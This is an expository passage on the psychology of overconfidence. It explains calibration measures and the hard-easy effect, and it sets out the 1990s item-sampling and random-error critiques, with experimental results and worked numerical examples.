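# Are people overconfident, or does the evidence make them look so? The item-sampling and random-error critiques

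## How overconfidence is measured, and the claim that was challenged

Psychologists call people overconfident when they are surer of their answers than their accuracy justifies. From the 1970s on, psychologists reported overconfidence in many experiments, most of them built on general-knowledge quizzes. The work belonged to a larger programme, "heuristics and biases", in which Daniel Kahneman, Amos Tversky and others argued that people judge probabilities by rules of thumb and so make systematic errors. McKenzie, in a history of this research, notes that its experimenters deliberately chose situations where the rule of thumb and the correct statistical rule give different answers, because only those situations can reveal an error. In the 1990s critics raised a related worry that the choice of questions and the analysis of the answers had created much of the reported overconfidence.

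### The standard experiment

A typical question is whether the Suez Canal or the Panama Canal is longer, the opening example in *The Effects of Gender and Instructions*, a 1981 report by Sarah Lichtenstein and Baruch Fischhoff of the Oregon firm Decision Research. The participant picks a canal and then writes down the probability that the answer is right. Psychologists call this the half-range scale. It runs from 50% to 100% because a blind guess between two answers is right half the time. In *How Well Do Probability Experts Assess Probabilities?* (1980), Lichtenstein and Fischhoff told participants that .6 meant about 6 chances in 10 of being correct, .5 was for a pure guess, and 1.0 meant absolute certainty.

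A single answer cannot show whether a person's confidence is appropriate, because someone who is 70% sure should still be wrong 30% of the time. Researchers instead check calibration across many answers, meaning how closely the probabilities people state match how often they are right. When a well-calibrated person is 70% confident in each of a set of answers, 70% of them are correct.

To draw a calibration curve, the experimenter sorts the answers by stated confidence, works out the proportion correct at each level, and plots that proportion against the confidence. Perfect calibration gives a diagonal line, and a curve below the diagonal means overconfidence at those levels. The overconfidence score reduces all this to one number:

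overconfidence score = mean confidence − proportion correct

A negative score is underconfidence. Suppose a person answers 100 questions with the following (invented) results:

| Stated confidence | Answers | Correct | Proportion correct | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 30 | 18 | 60% | 0 |
| 80% | 40 | 28 | 70% | +10 |
| 100% | 30 | 24 | 80% | +20 |
| All (mean 80%) | 100 | 70 | 70% | +10 |

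Mean confidence is 80%, 70 answers are correct, and the score is +10 points. This score is the average of the gaps in the last column, weighted by the number of answers at each confidence level, so gaps in opposite directions can cancel. In the textbook *The Psychology of Judgment and Decision Making*, Plous describes a person who is 60% confident on half the questions and 100% confident on the rest, but 80% accurate on both halves. That person scores zero despite being poorly calibrated.

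For that reason many studies also report a calibration index, the weighted average of the squared gaps, which is zero for perfect calibration. In the example it is 0.3 × 0² + 0.4 × 0.1² + 0.3 × 0.2² = 0.016. Squaring keeps positive and negative gaps from cancelling but loses the direction of the error. In their 1980 study, Lichtenstein and Fischhoff found almost the same index for untrained people (.0118) and experts on probability judgment (.0100), although the untrained people were overconfident by an average of 5.7 points and the experts were underconfident by an average of 6.8.

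Both measures need a lot of answers. Lichtenstein, Fischhoff and Phillips (1976), in *Calibration of Probabilities*, simulated a person who says 80% when 70% would be right and 20% when 35% would be right. On a 100-question test, the chance that such a person looks perfectly calibrated could be as high as one half. Experimenters therefore usually pool the answers of many people. But if a large group answers only a few questions, one that misleads nearly everybody, such as whether potatoes are native to Ireland or Bolivia, strongly affects the result. Lichtenstein and colleagues warned that perfect calibration is impossible on such "deceptive" items and recommended using many questions to guard against them. For the 500 questions of the 1980 study, secretaries went through almanacs with instructions, which Lichtenstein and Fischhoff themselves called vague, to make the test neither too hard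 nor too easy and to avoid deceptive items.

### The full-range scale

Some experiments present a single statement, such as "Absinthe is a precious stone", and ask for the probability that it is true. Any answer from 0% to 100% makes sense on this full-range scale.

Researchers can convert full-range answers to the half-range form. A response above 50% counts as choosing "true" with that confidence, and one below 50% counts as choosing "false" with a confidence of 100% minus the response. A forecaster who gives rain a 10% chance is 90% confident that it will stay dry, and is correct if it does. A response of exactly 50% favours neither answer, and Lichtenstein and colleagues counted half of these as correct.

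The conversion can change the score. Suppose a person gives ten statements a 10% chance of being true, and three are true, then gives ten others a 90% chance, and seven are true. The mean response is 50% and half the statements are true, so subtracting one from the other gives a score of zero. After conversion, all twenty answers have 90% confidence and 14 are correct, so the score is +20 points. On an unconverted calibration curve, the same error appears as a line flatter than the diagonal, above it at the left end and below it at the right.

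### The finding as it stood by 1990

Lichtenstein, Fischhoff and Phillips published an updated review in 1982. Perceptronics' *The Psychology of Confidence*, the final report on a US Office of Naval Research contract, summarizes its results. A typical study might find a mean confidence of 80% with 65% of answers correct, an overconfidence score of +15 points. As confidence rose from 50% to 100%, accuracy might rise only from 50% to 80%. The gap was largest at the top of the scale, where people who said they were certain were wrong about one time in five.

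Plous describes a 1977 series of experiments by Fischhoff, Paul Slovic and Lichtenstein in which participants gave odds instead of probabilities. Answers given odds of 100 to 1 were correct 73% of the time. The experimenters also asked 42 people whether they would bet money on answers they had rated at 50 to 1 or better, and 39 agreed, on terms that would have cost them more than $140 in total.

Other studies asked people for ranges instead of choices, such as a low and a high figure with a 98% chance of enclosing the true value. If people judged their uncertainty accurately, only 2% of true values would fall outside these ranges. The reviewers found that 20% to 50% did. Psychologists now often call this excess certainty overprecision.

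Lichtenstein and Fischhoff reported in 1977 that overconfidence was largest when people did little better than chance, shrank as accuracy rose, and turned into underconfidence beyond about 80% correct. This pattern is called the hard-easy effect. On two hard tasks, people who judged whether children's drawings came from Europe or Asia were 68% confident but right 53% of the time, and those who predicted whether stocks would rise or fall were 65% confident but right 47% of the time.

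Fischhoff and Slovic (1978), in *A Little Learning*, accidentally produced both overconfidence and underconfidence with one task. They believed people could not tell American from European handwriting, and expected a few labelled examples to raise confidence but not accuracy. Without the examples, participants got 53% right with a mean confidence of 64.5%. With them, accuracy rose to 77% but mean confidence rose only to 74.5%, which left participants slightly underconfident.

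Confidence falls as questions get harder, but by less than accuracy does. Across 16 experiments and parts of experiments that Lichtenstein and Fischhoff ran, mean confidence and accuracy correlated at .91, but accuracy ranged from 43% to 92% while mean confidence ranged only from 65% to 86%.

Some of these data were open to an obvious objection. If a researcher labels questions "hard" because the participants got them wrong, and then measures overconfidence on those same answers, the sorting itself exaggerates the effect. Lichtenstein and Fischhoff acknowledged this and gave a hard test and an easy test to two new groups. The curves were essentially the same as before. For the 1980 study they defined difficulty in advance, using the ratio of the two populations, distances or dates in each question, on the assumption that closer numbers are harder to tell apart. Ten of the twelve untrained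 participants were still underconfident on the easy half. When accuracy changed by 10 points between the halves, the untrained group's confidence changed by an average of 3.7 points.

Removing one artefact therefore did not eliminate the effect. Lichtenstein and Fischhoff still said that it can be viewed as a regression effect, in which cases that are extreme on one quantity tend to be less extreme on another that is imperfectly correlated with it.

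### Attempts to remove it

Overconfidence would not be very interesting if it disappeared when people tried harder or understood the task better. Fischhoff reviewed attempts to reduce it in a 1982 chapter on "debiasing". Higher stakes, clearer instructions and simple warnings made little or no difference. Gigerenzer, Hoffrage and Kleinbölting (1991), in *Probabilistic Mental Models*, quote his verdict that the manipulations had "so far proven relatively ineffective" and that overconfidence was "moderately robust". But they overstate the result when they say the attempts were "all to no avail". According to Perceptronics' summary of the chapter, intensive training with personal feedback helped, as did asking people for reasons why they might be wrong.

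In *A Little Learning*, Fischhoff and Slovic warned one group of participants that the task with the children's drawings was virtually impossible. That group's mean confidence was about 63%, which was 4 to 5 points lower than in the groups without the warning but still above the 50% that would have been appropriate.

Changing the procedure did not help either. In *Categorical Confidence*, Fischhoff, MacGregor and Lichtenstein had people sort questions into piles by how much they knew and then give one probability per pile, and the results matched those of the usual method. They also doubted the few remedies that seemed to work, because these may only have told people whether to raise or lower their probabilities. The eight experts in the 1980 study partly fit this suspicion. All knew the literature on overconfidence, and all came out underconfident. But they adjusted their confidence to the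 difficulty of the questions better than the untrained group did, though still far from fully.

### The usual explanation

Most researchers looked for the cause of overconfidence in how people handle evidence. Koriat, Lichtenstein and Fischhoff (1980) gave the best-known explanation of this kind in *Reasons for Confidence*. They proposed that a person who leans towards an answer searches memory mainly for reasons that support it, or gives those reasons more weight when reviewing the evidence, so the person's confidence reflects a one-sided case.

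If that is right, making people consider the other side should reduce overconfidence. In the first experiment, 68 participants (after exclusions) answered ten questions in the ordinary way, then ten more after writing down every reason they could find for and against each alternative. The overconfidence score fell from 9.1 points to 2.8. Mean confidence dropped by 2.3 points and accuracy rose by 4, so most of the fall came from better answers, although the rise in accuracy was not statistically significant on its own.

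A second experiment tried to isolate the active ingredient. Participants first chose an answer, and then wrote one supporting reason, one contradicting reason, or one of each. The scores changed as follows:

| Reasons written | Score without reasons | Score with reasons |
|---|---|---|
| Supporting | +9.8 | +9.4 |
| Contradicting | +7.4 | +5.2 |
| Both | +6.7 | +5.7 |

Writing supporting reasons changed almost nothing, as one would expect if people already think of them unprompted. The calibration index improved significantly only in the group that wrote contradicting reasons. That group's overconfidence score fell only slightly, and the drop was not significant. Koriat and colleagues also had to leave out 11 of the group's 66 members, who had written mostly supporting reasons despite being asked for contradicting ones.

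This is decent evidence that neglect of contrary reasons plays some part. It is much weaker evidence that such neglect accounts for the whole positive score, since a procedure can lower a score without removing what raised it. Koriat and colleagues also took their questions from an earlier pool, and on the hardest one only 32% of people had chosen the correct answer. That is well below the 50% expected from guessing between two choices, so whatever most people knew or half-remembered had led them to the wrong answer.

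### Three claims in one word

By the late 1980s the finding looked settled. Detlof von Winterfeldt and Ward Edwards called overconfidence "a reliable, reproducible finding" in a 1986 book, and Plous later wrote that no problem in judgment was "more prevalent and more potentially catastrophic". His examples included Pearl Harbor and the space shuttle *Challenger*. Extending the finding from almanac questions to disasters like these requires three separate claims.

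The narrowest claim is that overconfidence scores were positive in these experiments, at least on questions of moderate or greater difficulty. This was hardly disputed, and even Gigerenzer and colleagues, who set out to overturn the usual interpretation, described the effect as stable.

The further claim that the score would be positive for the questions people ordinarily meet had less evidence behind it, and the evidence was mixed. Plous cites 1990 studies by Lee Ross and colleagues in which people made more than 10,000 predictions about their own and others' behaviour and were some 10 to 15 points overconfident. Weather forecasters, however, must give a probability for whatever weather comes next, so no test writer selects their questions, and in US Weather Bureau data from 1967 and 1968, their probabilities of rain for the nearest period differed from the observed frequencies by only 3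 points on average. But they also had years of practice and prompt feedback, so their success doesn't show how untrained people would do.

Overconfidence came to be counted among the cognitive biases because of the claim that a biased mental process produces the positive score. The score does not establish this, however often experimenters repeat the result. A person who weighs evidence sensibly will still appear overconfident on a quiz full of misleading questions, and repeating the study with similar questions will give the same result.

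Two critiques in the 1990s challenged the inference from the scores to the broader claims. According to the item-sampling critique, experimenters had picked too many misleading questions, and people are well calibrated on questions drawn at random from a class of things they know. According to the random-error critique, random differences between a person's underlying judgment and the number they state can make them look overconfident even if the judgment is unbiased.

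## Experiments that drew the questions at random

Gerd Gigerenzer, Ulrich Hoffrage and Heinz Kleinbölting set out the item-sampling critique in 1991 as part of a general theory of confidence. They could not find any study of confidence in general knowledge that had defined a class of questions and drawn from it at random.

The idea came from Egon Brunswik, a psychologist trained in Vienna. *The Role of Representative Design in an Ecological Approach to Cognition* (Dhami, Hertwig and Hoffrage, 2004) recounts his complaint that psychologists sampled people carefully but generalized freely from whatever tasks they had made up. He wanted them to sample tasks too. In confidence research, a representative item sample is a set of questions drawn at random from a defined class, such as all pairs of large German cities. A selected item sample is a set that an experimenter or test writer picks in some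 other way.

### How the theory works

Suppose someone is asked whether Heidelberg or Bonn has more inhabitants. According to the theory, the person first tries to remember the answer or work it out by logic. If they recall that Heidelberg has between 100,000 and 200,000 inhabitants and Bonn has more than 290,000, they will choose Bonn and report 100% confidence. Because memory can be wrong, some answers given with 100% confidence will be mistakes.

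If recall fails, the person thinks of the two cities as members of a larger group, such as all cities in Germany. Within that group, some facts about a city are cues to its size, such as whether it has a soccer team in the Bundesliga, the top German league. Gigerenzer and colleagues call the group a reference class. They call the combination of this class, its cues and the person's beliefs about the cues' reliability a probabilistic mental model.

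The person then tries the cues one at a time, starting with the most reliable. A cue is usable only if the person knows that one city has the feature and the other lacks it. The soccer cue fails for Heidelberg and Bonn because neither had a Bundesliga team. Several others fail too, such as whether a city is a state capital or has a shorter licence-plate code than the other. The person may eventually reach a cue that works, such as Bonn having been the capital of West Germany.

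The search stops there. The person chooses the city that the cue favours and gives their estimate of the cue's reliability as their confidence. If no cue is usable, the person guesses and reports 50% confidence.

In this account, a single cue determines both the answer and the confidence, so there is no one-sided search for reasons of the kind Koriat, Lichtenstein and Fischhoff had proposed. Gigerenzer and colleagues expected that asking people for contrary reasons would have no overall effect, because further cues were as likely to support the chosen answer as to oppose it. They cited the weak results of Koriat's second experiment and a 1982 replication by Fischhoff and MacGregor, in which asking for contrary reasons had no effect.

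The theory depends on the difference between how reliable a person believes a cue is (its cue validity) and how reliable it actually is (its ecological validity). For two cities *a* and *b*:

ecological validity = probability that *a* is larger, given that *a* has the feature and *b* lacks it

Among West German cities with more than 100,000 inhabitants in 1988–89, the soccer cue had an ecological validity of .91, meaning that in 91% of the pairs where only one city had a Bundesliga team, that city was larger.

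If people's cue validities match the ecological validities, their confidence will match their accuracy on a random sample of pairs. Gigerenzer and colleagues assumed that the two validities match closely, on average across a group, when people have repeated experience with the reference class. They called this "a bold assumption" but supported it with research suggesting that people almost automatically register how often things happen.

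### How a test can create overconfidence

The table shows a hypothetical person's results on three invented tests, each with 100 pairs that the soccer cue separates. The person knows exactly how often the cue is right, uses nothing else, and says "91%" every time.

| Choice of pairs | Pairs where the cue is wrong | Correct answers | Mean confidence | Overconfidence score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Typical random sample | 9 | 91% | 91% | 0 |
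| Extra exceptions added | 40 | 60% | 91% | +31 |
| All exceptions removed | 0 | 100% | 91% | −9 |

The person has the same knowledge and reasons in the same way on all three tests. Only the choice of pairs changes the score.

Gigerenzer and colleagues thought that general-knowledge quizzes resemble the test with extra exceptions, because quiz writers want questions that are fairly hard and sometimes misleading. A writer might well ask whether New York or Rome is farther north, which almost everyone gets wrong (it is Rome), but would be unlikely to ask the same about Berlin and Rome.

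A positive score could therefore mean that people overrate their cues or that the test contains too many exceptions. Random sampling can distinguish these explanations, because people who overrate their cues should also be overconfident on a random sample.

### The 1991 experiments

For their first experiment, Gigerenzer and colleagues listed the 65 West German cities with more than 100,000 inhabitants, drew 25 at random, and paired each city with every other to make 300 questions. Eighty students at the University of Konstanz chose the larger city in each pair and rated their confidence on the half-range scale. They also answered 50 general-knowledge questions from an earlier study, such as whether Buddha or Aristotle was born first.

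The second experiment used 97 new students and a new random sample of 21 cities, which made 210 pairs. This time the experimenters told the students explicitly that X% of the answers they were X% confident in should be correct.

| Experiment and questions | Mean confidence | Correct | Overconfidence score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, random city pairs | 70.8% | 71.7% | −0.9 |
| 1, selected questions | 66.7% | 52.9% | +13.8 |
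| 2, random city pairs | 78.1% | 75.3% | +2.8 |
| 2, selected questions | 71.6% | 56.2% | +15.4 |

The students showed the usual overconfidence on the selected questions and almost none on the random ones. In the first experiment, the choice of questions affected overconfidence far more than two standard remedies did. Warning half the students about overconfidence made no difference, and offering a prize made it slightly worse.

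But calibration on the random pairs was not perfect. When students in the first experiment said they were certain, they were right 90.8% of the time, compared with 72.4% on the selected questions. Underconfidence at the low end of the scale cancelled this overconfidence in the overall score. In the second experiment, 60 of the 97 students were overconfident on the random pairs. Students who used a full-range scale were overconfident by an average of 3.7 points on these pairs, about three standard errors above zero.

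Gigerenzer and colleagues also tested whether city questions suit people better than a mixture of topics. They matched each of the 50 general-knowledge questions with a city question of the same difficulty, measured by the percentage of correct answers. The calibration curve for the matched city questions showed the same overconfidence as the curve for general knowledge, so the subject matter was not responsible. But the result fits an explanation based on difficulty just as well, since the two sets of questions were equally hard.

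Peter Juslin, a Swedish psychologist, independently developed a similar theory. In a 1994 paper he attributed overconfidence to the informal way experimenters choose almanac questions. He had already drawn questions at random from several familiar domains for a 1991 study, and Gigerenzer and colleagues reported that overconfidence across those domains was close to zero. According to Dhami and colleagues, Juslin and his co-workers repeatedly found the same contrast between selected and representative samples.

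### Selection or difficulty?

The random city pairs were much easier than the selected questions. In the first experiment, students got 72% of the pairs right, compared with 53% of the selected questions. Given the hard-easy effect alone, we would expect less overconfidence on the easier set. Hoffrage (2011), in *Recognition judgments and the performance of the recognition heuristic*, acknowledged that the 1991 results could be read as just another example of that effect.

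Dale Griffin and Amos Tversky favoured that reading. In an experiment reported in 1992, they drew pairs of US states at random and asked people which state ranked higher on attributes such as population. For population, mean confidence was 75% and accuracy 68%. People were overconfident on every attribute, and more so on the harder ones.

According to Tversky (1992), in *Decision Under Conflict*, people focus on the strength of evidence, such as how warm a letter of recommendation is, and give too little attention to its weight, such as how credible the writer is. They become overconfident when the evidence is strong but has little weight, and underconfident when it is weak but has great weight. This account fits hard questions if people have a clear impression that one answer is right but that impression is a poor guide to the truth.

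In *Overconfidence in Probability and Frequency Judgments*, Brenner, Koehler and colleagues (1996) also argued against Gigerenzer and colleagues, whose account predicts that random sampling will eliminate both overconfidence and the hard-easy effect, however difficult the questions. Brenner and colleagues said that both predictions had failed. They cited 25 data sets based on random samples, which Juslin, Olsson and Björkman had summarized in 1995. Confidence matched accuracy on average across the 25 sets. But all five sets with accuracy of 65% or less showed overconfidence, with a mean of 7 points, and all four with accuracy above 78% showed underconfidence, with a mean of 5 points.

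This evidence is weaker than it looks because sorting data sets by their accuracy exaggerates the hard-easy effect, just as sorting individual questions that way does. Brenner and colleagues noted that a negative correlation between the score and accuracy was to be expected "on purely statistical grounds".

Some older results also suggest that difficulty is not the whole explanation. In a 1987 study by Ronis and Yates, people got more general-knowledge questions right than predictions of basketball games, yet they were more overconfident about general knowledge, the reverse of the hard-easy effect. Gigerenzer and colleagues could explain this, because a test writer can choose tricky quiz questions but cannot know in advance which games will have surprising results. They also cited a 1988 experiment in which Keren showed people letters for a short or a long time. Accuracy was 63.5% with short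 exposures and 77.2% with long ones, but overconfidence was not significantly different from zero in either. But another of Keren's visual tasks produced considerable underconfidence, which Gigerenzer and colleagues admitted their theory could not explain.

The clearest test would compare a hard random sample with an easy one. Hoffrage's first attempt failed because German students did as well on pairs of US cities as on pairs of German cities, with about 76% correct on both. He then asked 100 students in Salzburg about random pairs of famous people. The students had to say who was born earlier, which was fairly easy, and who lived longer, which was hard.

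| Question | Mean confidence | Correct | Overconfidence score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who was born earlier? | 76.8% | 73.5% | +3.3 |
| Who lived longer? | 62.3% | 57.1% | +5.2 |

Accuracy differed by 16 points between the two kinds of question, but overconfidence differed by only 1.9. The questions about length of life were about as hard as the selected questions in the second 1991 experiment, where the overconfidence score was +15.4. Comparing different topics and students is risky, but a gap of 10 points at almost the same accuracy suggests that selection affects overconfidence apart from difficulty. Juslin, Winman and Olsson later made this kind of comparison across many more studies.

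Still, neither of Hoffrage's scores was zero, and the students in Griffin and Tversky's experiment were 7 points overconfident about state populations. Harvey (1997) reviewed the debate and concluded that some overconfidence seemed to remain when the questions were representative. So the evidence supports a weaker claim than the one made in 1991: random sampling removes much of the overconfidence found with selected questions, but not always all of it.

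### What counts as a representative sample

Brenner and colleagues also doubted that anyone could define the right population of questions. They agreed that a test full of questions like the one about Rome and New York would produce overconfidence. But they denied that such questions are deceptive, because a surprising fact can be a very good test of geographical knowledge.

Hoffrage's later work gives this objection some support. The 1991 experiments used cities with more than 100,000 inhabitants, which is an arbitrary threshold. When Hoffrage tried four different population thresholds, the validity of one cue fell from 77% to 0%, and the validity of many others changed too. A person who has learned the cues from one set of cities could therefore look overconfident or underconfident on a random sample from another set.

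Random sampling makes a test representative of a class of questions, but the experimenter still has to choose the class, and Hoffrage's failed experiment shows how much that choice can matter. He had matched the US and German pairs by population rank and drawn them in the same random way, and they turned out equally difficult. Yet the students were 3.8 points overconfident about the German cities and 3.7 points underconfident about the US ones.

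For this reason, Brenner and colleagues thought that real forecasts were a better test than almanac questions. They listed several studies that had found overconfidence where nobody had picked the questions for their difficulty:

- physicians judging whether patients had pneumonia
- economists forecasting recessions
- amateur bridge players predicting whether contracts would succeed
- players predicting their opponents' moves in a game

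These examples rule out tricky quiz questions as the only source of overconfidence. They are weaker evidence against the theory of probabilistic mental models, which predicts good calibration only when people have learned how reliable their cues are. Recessions are rare, so economists get few chances to learn what predicts them. Weather forecasters, who get feedback every day, were much better calibrated. But if people often make forecasts without having learned how reliable their cues are, overconfidence could still be common outside the laboratory.

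### Can confidence in one answer be compared with a frequency?

Gigerenzer (1991) raised a more basic objection in *How to Make Cognitive Illusions Disappear*, one that would apply however experimenters chose the questions. He called comparing confidence with the proportion correct "comparing apples with oranges", because confidence in one answer is a probability for a single event, while the proportion correct is a frequency over many answers.

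Gigerenzer argued that a gap between confidence and the proportion correct does not violate probability theory on either the frequentist or the subjectivist view. Frequentists such as the mathematician Richard von Mises define probability as a frequency in a long series of events, so they do not assign probabilities to single events. Subjectivists such as Bruno de Finetti do, but they treat these probabilities as degrees of belief and require only that a person's beliefs be consistent with each other.

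He proposed comparing frequencies with frequencies instead. In the first 1991 experiment, students also estimated how many of each block of 50 questions they had answered correctly. On the selected questions, their estimates were too low by an average of only about 1 answer in 50, even though their confidence in individual answers was far too high. On the random city pairs they underestimated themselves by about 9 answers in 50. The second experiment gave similar results:

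| Questions in experiment 2 | Mean confidence | Estimated correct | Actually correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random city pairs | 78.1% | 63.5% | 75.3% |
| Selected questions | 71.6% | 52.0% | 56.2% |

Gigerenzer and colleagues had predicted this pattern. They argued that when people estimate how many questions they answered correctly, the reference class is earlier quizzes of the same kind rather than German cities. Since quizzes usually contain tricky questions, the estimate is about right for a typical quiz and too low for a random sample. They added that wishful thinking could hardly explain overconfidence if it affected single answers but not totals.

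In interviews after the second experiment, most students who had expected mistakes among their "100%" answers said that they had been certain of each answer and didn't know which ones would be wrong.

Brenner and colleagues answered the apples-and-oranges objection on practical grounds. Experimenters tell participants to use the scale so that 70% of their "70%" answers are correct, and have sometimes paid them by that rule. Participants whose answers don't fit the rule have at least failed to use the scale as instructed. This matters because people use probabilities to inform one another. A client whose lawyer is "99%" sure of winning can reasonably complain on learning that the lawyer wins only 75% of such cases.

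This answer is convincing on the practical question, whatever one thinks probability means. Gigerenzer's objection also creates a problem for his own experiments. The main result from the random city pairs was that mean confidence (70.8%) almost equalled accuracy (71.7%). If that comparison is meaningless, it cannot show that people are well calibrated either.

Brenner and colleagues then tested Gigerenzer's further claim that overconfidence disappears when people judge frequencies. First, 206 Stanford students described their own personalities and answered 78 questions about their habits, preferences and choice of occupation, including whether they enjoyed gambling. Another 39 students received two personality profiles, one of which was extrovert, intuitive and decisive. Half predicted the answers of one randomly chosen student with each profile and said how confident they were. The others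 predicted what most students with each profile had answered and estimated the percentage who had given that answer.

The two groups had almost identical results, and both were overconfident. Overall, mean confidence was 72.1% and accuracy was 59.6%, an overconfidence score of +12.5 points. In a version run in Israel, with prizes for the most accurate participants, confidence was 76.9% and accuracy was 56.7%.

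This result refutes the idea that asking for frequencies is enough to eliminate overconfidence. It is much weaker evidence against the theory of probabilistic mental models, because Gigerenzer and colleagues had said explicitly that frequency judgments can be badly calibrated too. Brenner and colleagues gave much the same explanation as Gigerenzer and colleagues for the difference between confidence and estimated totals, which is that people normally use different evidence for the two judgments. In the Stanford experiment, however, both groups had the same evidence, a personality profile, and made the same judgments from it.

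The experiment also provides little evidence about item sampling, because Brenner and colleagues chose the 50 questions about habits and preferences to cover a wide range of activities and attitudes rather than drawing them at random from a defined class. But they did find signs of poor reasoning. The predictions closely followed other students' ratings of which answer seemed most typical of the profile, with correlations of .96 and .89 for the two profiles. People who had seen no profile estimated how students in general would answer, and their estimates matched the real answers better than the predictions did. The participants who made the predictions had relied too heavily on the profile and too little on what they knew about students as a whole.

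## Reanalyses and models of random error

Random sampling addresses the choice of questions, but not errors in the numbers people write down. Someone who is about 80% sure of an answer might write 70% on one occasion and 90% on another. The random-error critique is about how such errors affect the results.

### Opposite conclusions from the same data

The critique started from a contradiction between two areas of research. In *Simultaneous Overconfidence and Underconfidence*, Erev, Wallsten and Budescu (1994) noted that studies of how people revise their opinions had generally found underconfidence, while calibration studies had generally found overconfidence.

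In a study of opinion revision, the experimenter knows the correct probability. Suppose one bag holds 70% red chips and 30% blue, and another holds the reverse. The experimenter picks a bag at random and draws three red chips and one blue, putting each chip back before the next draw. By Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for updating a probability on new evidence, the chance that this is the mostly red bag is now 84%. The experimenter compares people's average estimate with 84%. In these studies, the averages were usually too close to 50%, a pattern psychologists called conservatism.

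In a general-knowledge quiz, nobody knows the correct probability for a single answer, so the experimenter calculates what share of the answers rated at, say, 90% were right.

The two groups of researchers were therefore averaging in different directions. Budescu and Johnson (2011), in *A model-based approach for the analysis of the calibration of probability judgments*, distinguish two standards of calibration:

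- Quiz studies require that, among all statements a person rates at *c*, a proportion *c* are true.
- Studies of opinion revision require that, among all statements with a probability *p* of being true, the person's mean rating is *p*.

Nobody whose ratings contain random error can meet both standards. Write *C* for the rating and *P* for the correct probability. The quiz standard implies that the covariance of *C* and *P* equals the variance of *C*, and the other standard implies that it equals the variance of *P*. If both hold, then

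Var(*C* − *P*) = Var(*C*) + Var(*P*) − 2 Cov(*C*, *P*) = 0

and every single rating must equal the correct probability.

Erev and colleagues reanalysed three existing studies and got opposite results from the same data. People looked underconfident when the analysis averaged their ratings at each objective probability, and overconfident when it computed accuracy at each rating.

### How random error produces both results

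To explain this, Erev and colleagues proposed that the probability a person states is a true judgment disturbed by random error. "True" here means what the person really thinks, whether or not it is correct. To see what error could do without any bias, they assumed that the true judgments were perfectly calibrated. The model still reproduced the typical findings.

In a constructed example, 400 of 1,200 statements have a 90% chance of being true, 400 have a 50% chance and 400 have a 10% chance. A person judges all of them correctly but makes random errors when giving ratings. They rate a quarter of the 90% statements and a quarter of the 10% statements at 50%. They rate a quarter of the 50% statements at 90% and another quarter at 10%.

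| Chance of being true | Rated 90% | Rated 50% | Rated 10% | Mean rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 300 | 100 | 0 | 80% |
| 50% | 100 | 200 | 100 | 50% |
| 10% | 0 | 100 | 300 | 20% |
| **Proportion true** | 80% | 50% | 20% | |

Someone who reads along the rows will conclude that the person is too cautious, because statements with a 90% chance of being true get a mean rating of only 80%. Someone who reads down the columns will conclude that the person is too extreme, because only 80% of the statements rated 90% are true.

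The column result is a regression effect. The statements rated 90% include 300 that deserve the rating and 100 that received it by mistake. No underrated statements offset these 100, because no statement in the example has a chance above 90%. In real data too, the highest ratings tend to include many that are too high because of random error. This could explain some of the errors people make when they say they are certain.

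Few real data sets allow both analyses, because the correct probabilities are seldom known. Budescu and Johnson estimated them for a basketball study that McGraw, Mellers and Ritov published in 2004. In one experiment, 45 people threw a ball three times from each of 12 spots and stated their confidence before throwing. Three throws are too few to show a person's chance of scoring from a spot, so Budescu and Johnson used a statistical model to estimate it from the distance, the side of the court and the person's overall success.

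The effect of distance depended on the direction of analysis. Among throws that people had rated equally likely to succeed, overconfidence increased with distance. But when Budescu and Johnson compared confidence with the estimated chance of success, people overestimated their chances less at longer distances, at least from the sides of the court. Random error could produce this difference. If confidence is a noisy measure of a throw's difficulty, the longer of two throws with the same rating will tend to be harder.

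### Does the overall score avoid the problem?

Brenner and colleagues accepted that the two analyses give different curves but denied that this casts doubt on overconfidence. The usual overconfidence score is the difference between two averages, and neither average depends on which variable the researcher plots against the other. They argued that if a data set looks overconfident in one analysis and underconfident in another, the researcher has used the wrong index, such as the slope of the curve.

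They illustrated the point with the participants in their personality experiment who had estimated percentages, because they could regress these estimates on the real percentages and vice versa. For the introverted, analytic and decisive profile, the correlation across the 78 questions was only .22, and the two regression lines had very different slopes. But the lines crossed at the means, 72% for the estimates and 56% for the real percentages. The mean estimate was too high on 87% of the questions.

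The reply is correct about the plotting, but this does not show that random error has no effect on the score. In the constructed example, whether the error affects the score depends on when it occurs.

Suppose the person first chooses "true" or "false" from their true judgment, and the error affects only the confidence they then state. They get 90% of the 800 clearer statements right and half of the other 400, or 76.7% overall. Their mean confidence is also 76.7%, so the overconfidence score is zero, as Brenner and colleagues would expect.

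Now suppose the experimenter uses a full-range scale and infers the choice from the rating. Mean confidence is still 76.7%. But 200 of the clearer statements have a mistaken rating of 50%. The person's true judgment would have got 90% of these right, but the usual scoring rule counts only half of them as correct. Accuracy falls to 70%, and the score becomes +6.7 points.

| Chance of being true | Mean confidence | Correct if choice comes first | Score | Correct if choice comes from rating | Score |
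|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 70% | 50% | +20 | 50% | +20 |
| 90% or 10% | 80% | 90% | −10 | 80% | 0 |
| All statements | 76.7% | 76.7% | 0 | 70% | +6.7 |

The same thing can happen in an ordinary two-choice quiz if the error arises in the person's thinking and not in their use of the scale. Someone who happens to recall unrepresentative evidence may choose the wrong answer because of it and also feel too sure. The error then lowers accuracy as well as affecting confidence. Brenner and colleagues' defence therefore works best when people settle on an answer first and the only random error is in turning a feeling of confidence into a number.

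### Errors at the ends of the scale

Even when the choice comes first, the score of zero in the example depends on the mixture of statements. The 50% statements alone give +20 points, and the clearer ones alone give −10, because of the scale-end effect. Confidence in a chosen answer cannot go below 50%, so any error on a 50% statement must raise it. In the example, confidence also cannot go above 90%, so any error on a clearer statement must lower it.

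A test with more uncertain statements will therefore produce overconfidence without any change in the person, so random error alone can produce a hard-easy effect. If 800 of the 1,200 statements had a 50% chance of being true, accuracy would be 63.3%, mean confidence 73.3% and the score +10. If all 1,200 were clear, accuracy would be 90%, mean confidence 80% and the score −10.

Juslin, Winman and Olsson (2000), in *Naive Empiricism and Dogmatism in Confidence Research*, give the general form of the argument. They write the stated probability on a given trial as

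*x* = *T* + *e*

where *T* is the true subjective probability and *e* is the response error. On the half-range scale, the score can only be zero or positive if accuracy is 50% or less, and only zero or negative if accuracy is 100%. At one extreme, a perfectly calibrated person who makes no errors scores zero on every test. At the other, someone who spreads their ratings evenly over the scale whatever the question has a mean confidence of 75% on every test, and so scores +25 when accuracy is 50% and −25 when it is 100%.

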